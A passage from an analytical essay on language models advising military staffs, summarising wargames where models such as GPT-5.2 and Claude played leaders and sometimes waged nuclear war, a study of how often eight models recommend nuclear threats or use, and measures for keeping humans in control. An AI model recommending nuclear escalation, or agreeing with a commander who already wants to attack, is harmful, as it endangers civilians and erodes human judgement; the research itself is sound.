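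The games also illustrate how opponents misread each other. Payne programmed occasional accidents that replaced a model's chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side that had the accident knew about it. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began with such an accident, although it had already chosen a nuclear campaign in one game and a final nuclear warning in the other. In another game, Claude was close to victory and took GPT-5.2's failure to follow through on a threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won.

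### From playing a president to advising a general

Payne's figures do not measure how often a headquarters with a language model would recommend nuclear weapons. They come from games in which a model played a president and each move it picked took effect without review. A model on a staff would give several drafts to officers, who could discuss them, and to a commander, who could reject them all. Most headquarters also have no authority to use nuclear weapons.

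Jensen and colleagues asked models to recommend an action rather than play a leader, which is closer to staff work. The team, from CSIS and Thunderforge's contractor Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, including 76 about escalation. They varied which country was making the decision and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear weapons.

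Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of these answers, compared with the 40 percent expected from picking at random among the five options. Most of the nuclear answers were threats. Zhipu's GLM had the highest rate, with threats in 22 percent of its answers and nuclear use in about 1 percent. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9 percent, but it also recommended no escalation most often, at 58 percent, so it can't simply be labeled "hawkish".

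Chinese models had both the highest and the lowest rates of threatening nuclear force, with Baidu's ERNIE the lowest, so the country that built a model is a poor guide to its advice. DeepSeek threatened nuclear force almost as often as GLM did. The differences between models matter to the PLA because it has requested GLM, DeepSeek and Qwen by name in procurement notices. A unit that chose among them on speed or price could change the advice its officers get without noticing.

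The answers also varied between runs, with all five runs agreeing on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. That is about the rate expected from a model that gives its usual answer 85 percent of the time, and a staff that asked such a model once would get a different answer about one time in seven. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The added pressure made nuclear recommendations more common for three models.

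*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. If reasoning in Chinese also changes a model's advice, American and Chinese staffs could ask the same open-weight model about the same crisis and form different views of what response is reasonable.

These tests leave out the most important part of a staff's work, thinking of the options. Jensen and colleagues put "no escalation" on every list, so a model only had to choose it. In the invented Taiwan crisis, the model never listed waiting as an option. Researchers could test for this by asking models to draft three options for a crisis and counting how often at least one avoids force. They would need to give human staffs the same task for comparison, because officers may also leave out concessions, which they tend to regard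 as a diplomat's job.

A commander who has time to review a model's advice can correct for much of its bias toward force. Suppose a model recommends force in 20 percent of crises in which waiting would be better. A commander who spends a day questioning the advice might reject 80 percent of those recommendations, and would then follow bad advice in 4 percent of such crises. If the commander had to hurry and rejected only 50 percent, the figure would rise to 10 percent. It might rise further if the model had learned to agree with its users and the commander already wanted to attack.

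### Could better information slow a crisis?

Language models might also make crises safer. A staff that gets its first options within an hour can spend the rest of the day checking them, and a model can generate alternatives that tired officers have missed. In the Taiwan crisis, it might flag that the PLA has not called up medical units or stockpiled blood, which an invasion would require. The American admiral would then have more reason to wait. A second model with access to the original documents might have caught the error about the Chinese ship before anyone launched an aircraft.

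The simulations give this argument some support. Gemini recommended no escalation in most of its answers to Jensen and colleagues, and GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost when Payne gave it no deadline. Models can therefore advise patience, and developers could probably train them to list a peaceful option every time. But no published test has shown that a staff with a model handles a crisis more calmly than a staff without one.

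Better information can calm a crisis or make it worse, depending on what it reveals. Evidence that the other side isn't preparing to attack makes waiting safer, but knowing exactly where its missile launchers are makes attacking more attractive, and makes the other side more nervous if it learns they have been found. The same command system may supply both kinds of information. Payne's games also suggest that identifying a danger isn't enough to avoid it. Gemini identified that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be cover for preparing a real strike, but still predicted a milder move, and GPT-5.2 destroyed Gemini's side.

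The time saved would help most if both sides used it for checking, and each would need reason to believe the other was doing so. This is a version of the security dilemma that plays out over hours instead of years.

### Human control, hotlines and talks

Governments have concentrated on keeping humans in charge. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now said something similar, according to Jensen and colleagues. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments have disavowed fairly easily an algorithm that launches weapons by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing one.

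The 2024 statement is useful because it rules out the most extreme use of AI and gives later talks something to build on. But it doesn't cover the advice given to the person in control, so a president could order a strike because of a false summary and the decision would still count as being under human control.

The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 also covers conventional operations, but its exact scope is uncertain. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on television the next day. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that it should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The first version would cover the agent that scheduled the fuel and missile deliveries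 in the Taiwan crisis, but the second probably would not. Boarding the Chinese ship would have complied with both versions.

A way to talk during a crisis would do more to reduce misreading. At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, according to statements from both governments quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The dialogue's next exchange was due in November, but it is unclear whether it took place.

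With such a channel, the American admiral could explain that the activity on Guam was a scheduling accident. The admiral would first have to know that it looked threatening, and the Chinese side would have to believe the explanation even though an attacker would say the same thing. The Chinese side would also have to take the call. In February 2023, after US forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary. A channel would be more credible in a large incident if the two sides regularly used it for small ones.

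*Advancing human control of military AI*, published by Brookings in September 2026 and written by an American and a Chinese author, proposes steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. Rules about uses could cover more staff work than a promise to keep a human involved. They might, for example, forbid software from recommending attacks on the other side's nuclear forces or the networks that control them. But neither country could inspect the other's headquarters to see what its AI agents recommend, and the same tool can plan an attack on a conventional missile base or a nuclear one. A joint proposal is more likely to contain terms that Beijing could accept, though an agreement between experts doesn't commit either country's armed forces.

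Researchers at Perry World House are more hopeful about such agreements. They argue that armed forces take up new technology slowly, so an agreement made now would stay relevant for years. That may be too optimistic for the United States, where Hegseth has ordered the Pentagon to install new commercial models within 30 days of release. The researchers also note that much military AI comes from companies whose testing standards are partly public, so negotiators can refer to those standards without revealing secret programmes. This argument is convincing for general models, but less so for the versions that each army trains on its own secret data.

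Some useful measures need no agreement between China and the United States. A headquarters could require a second analyst to read the original sources, without seeing the model's summary, before anyone acts on a report that could lead to force. It could also require every set of options to include one that avoids force. The first rule might have stopped the report about the Chinese ship before it circulated. Both rules take time, so commanders are most likely to drop them in the crises where they matter most, unless they have practised them in exercises.

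Formal arms control is little help for now. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. In November, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but announced no arms-control agreement, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Leaves China After Summit Pledges Nuclear-Risk Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have a tariff truce to settle.
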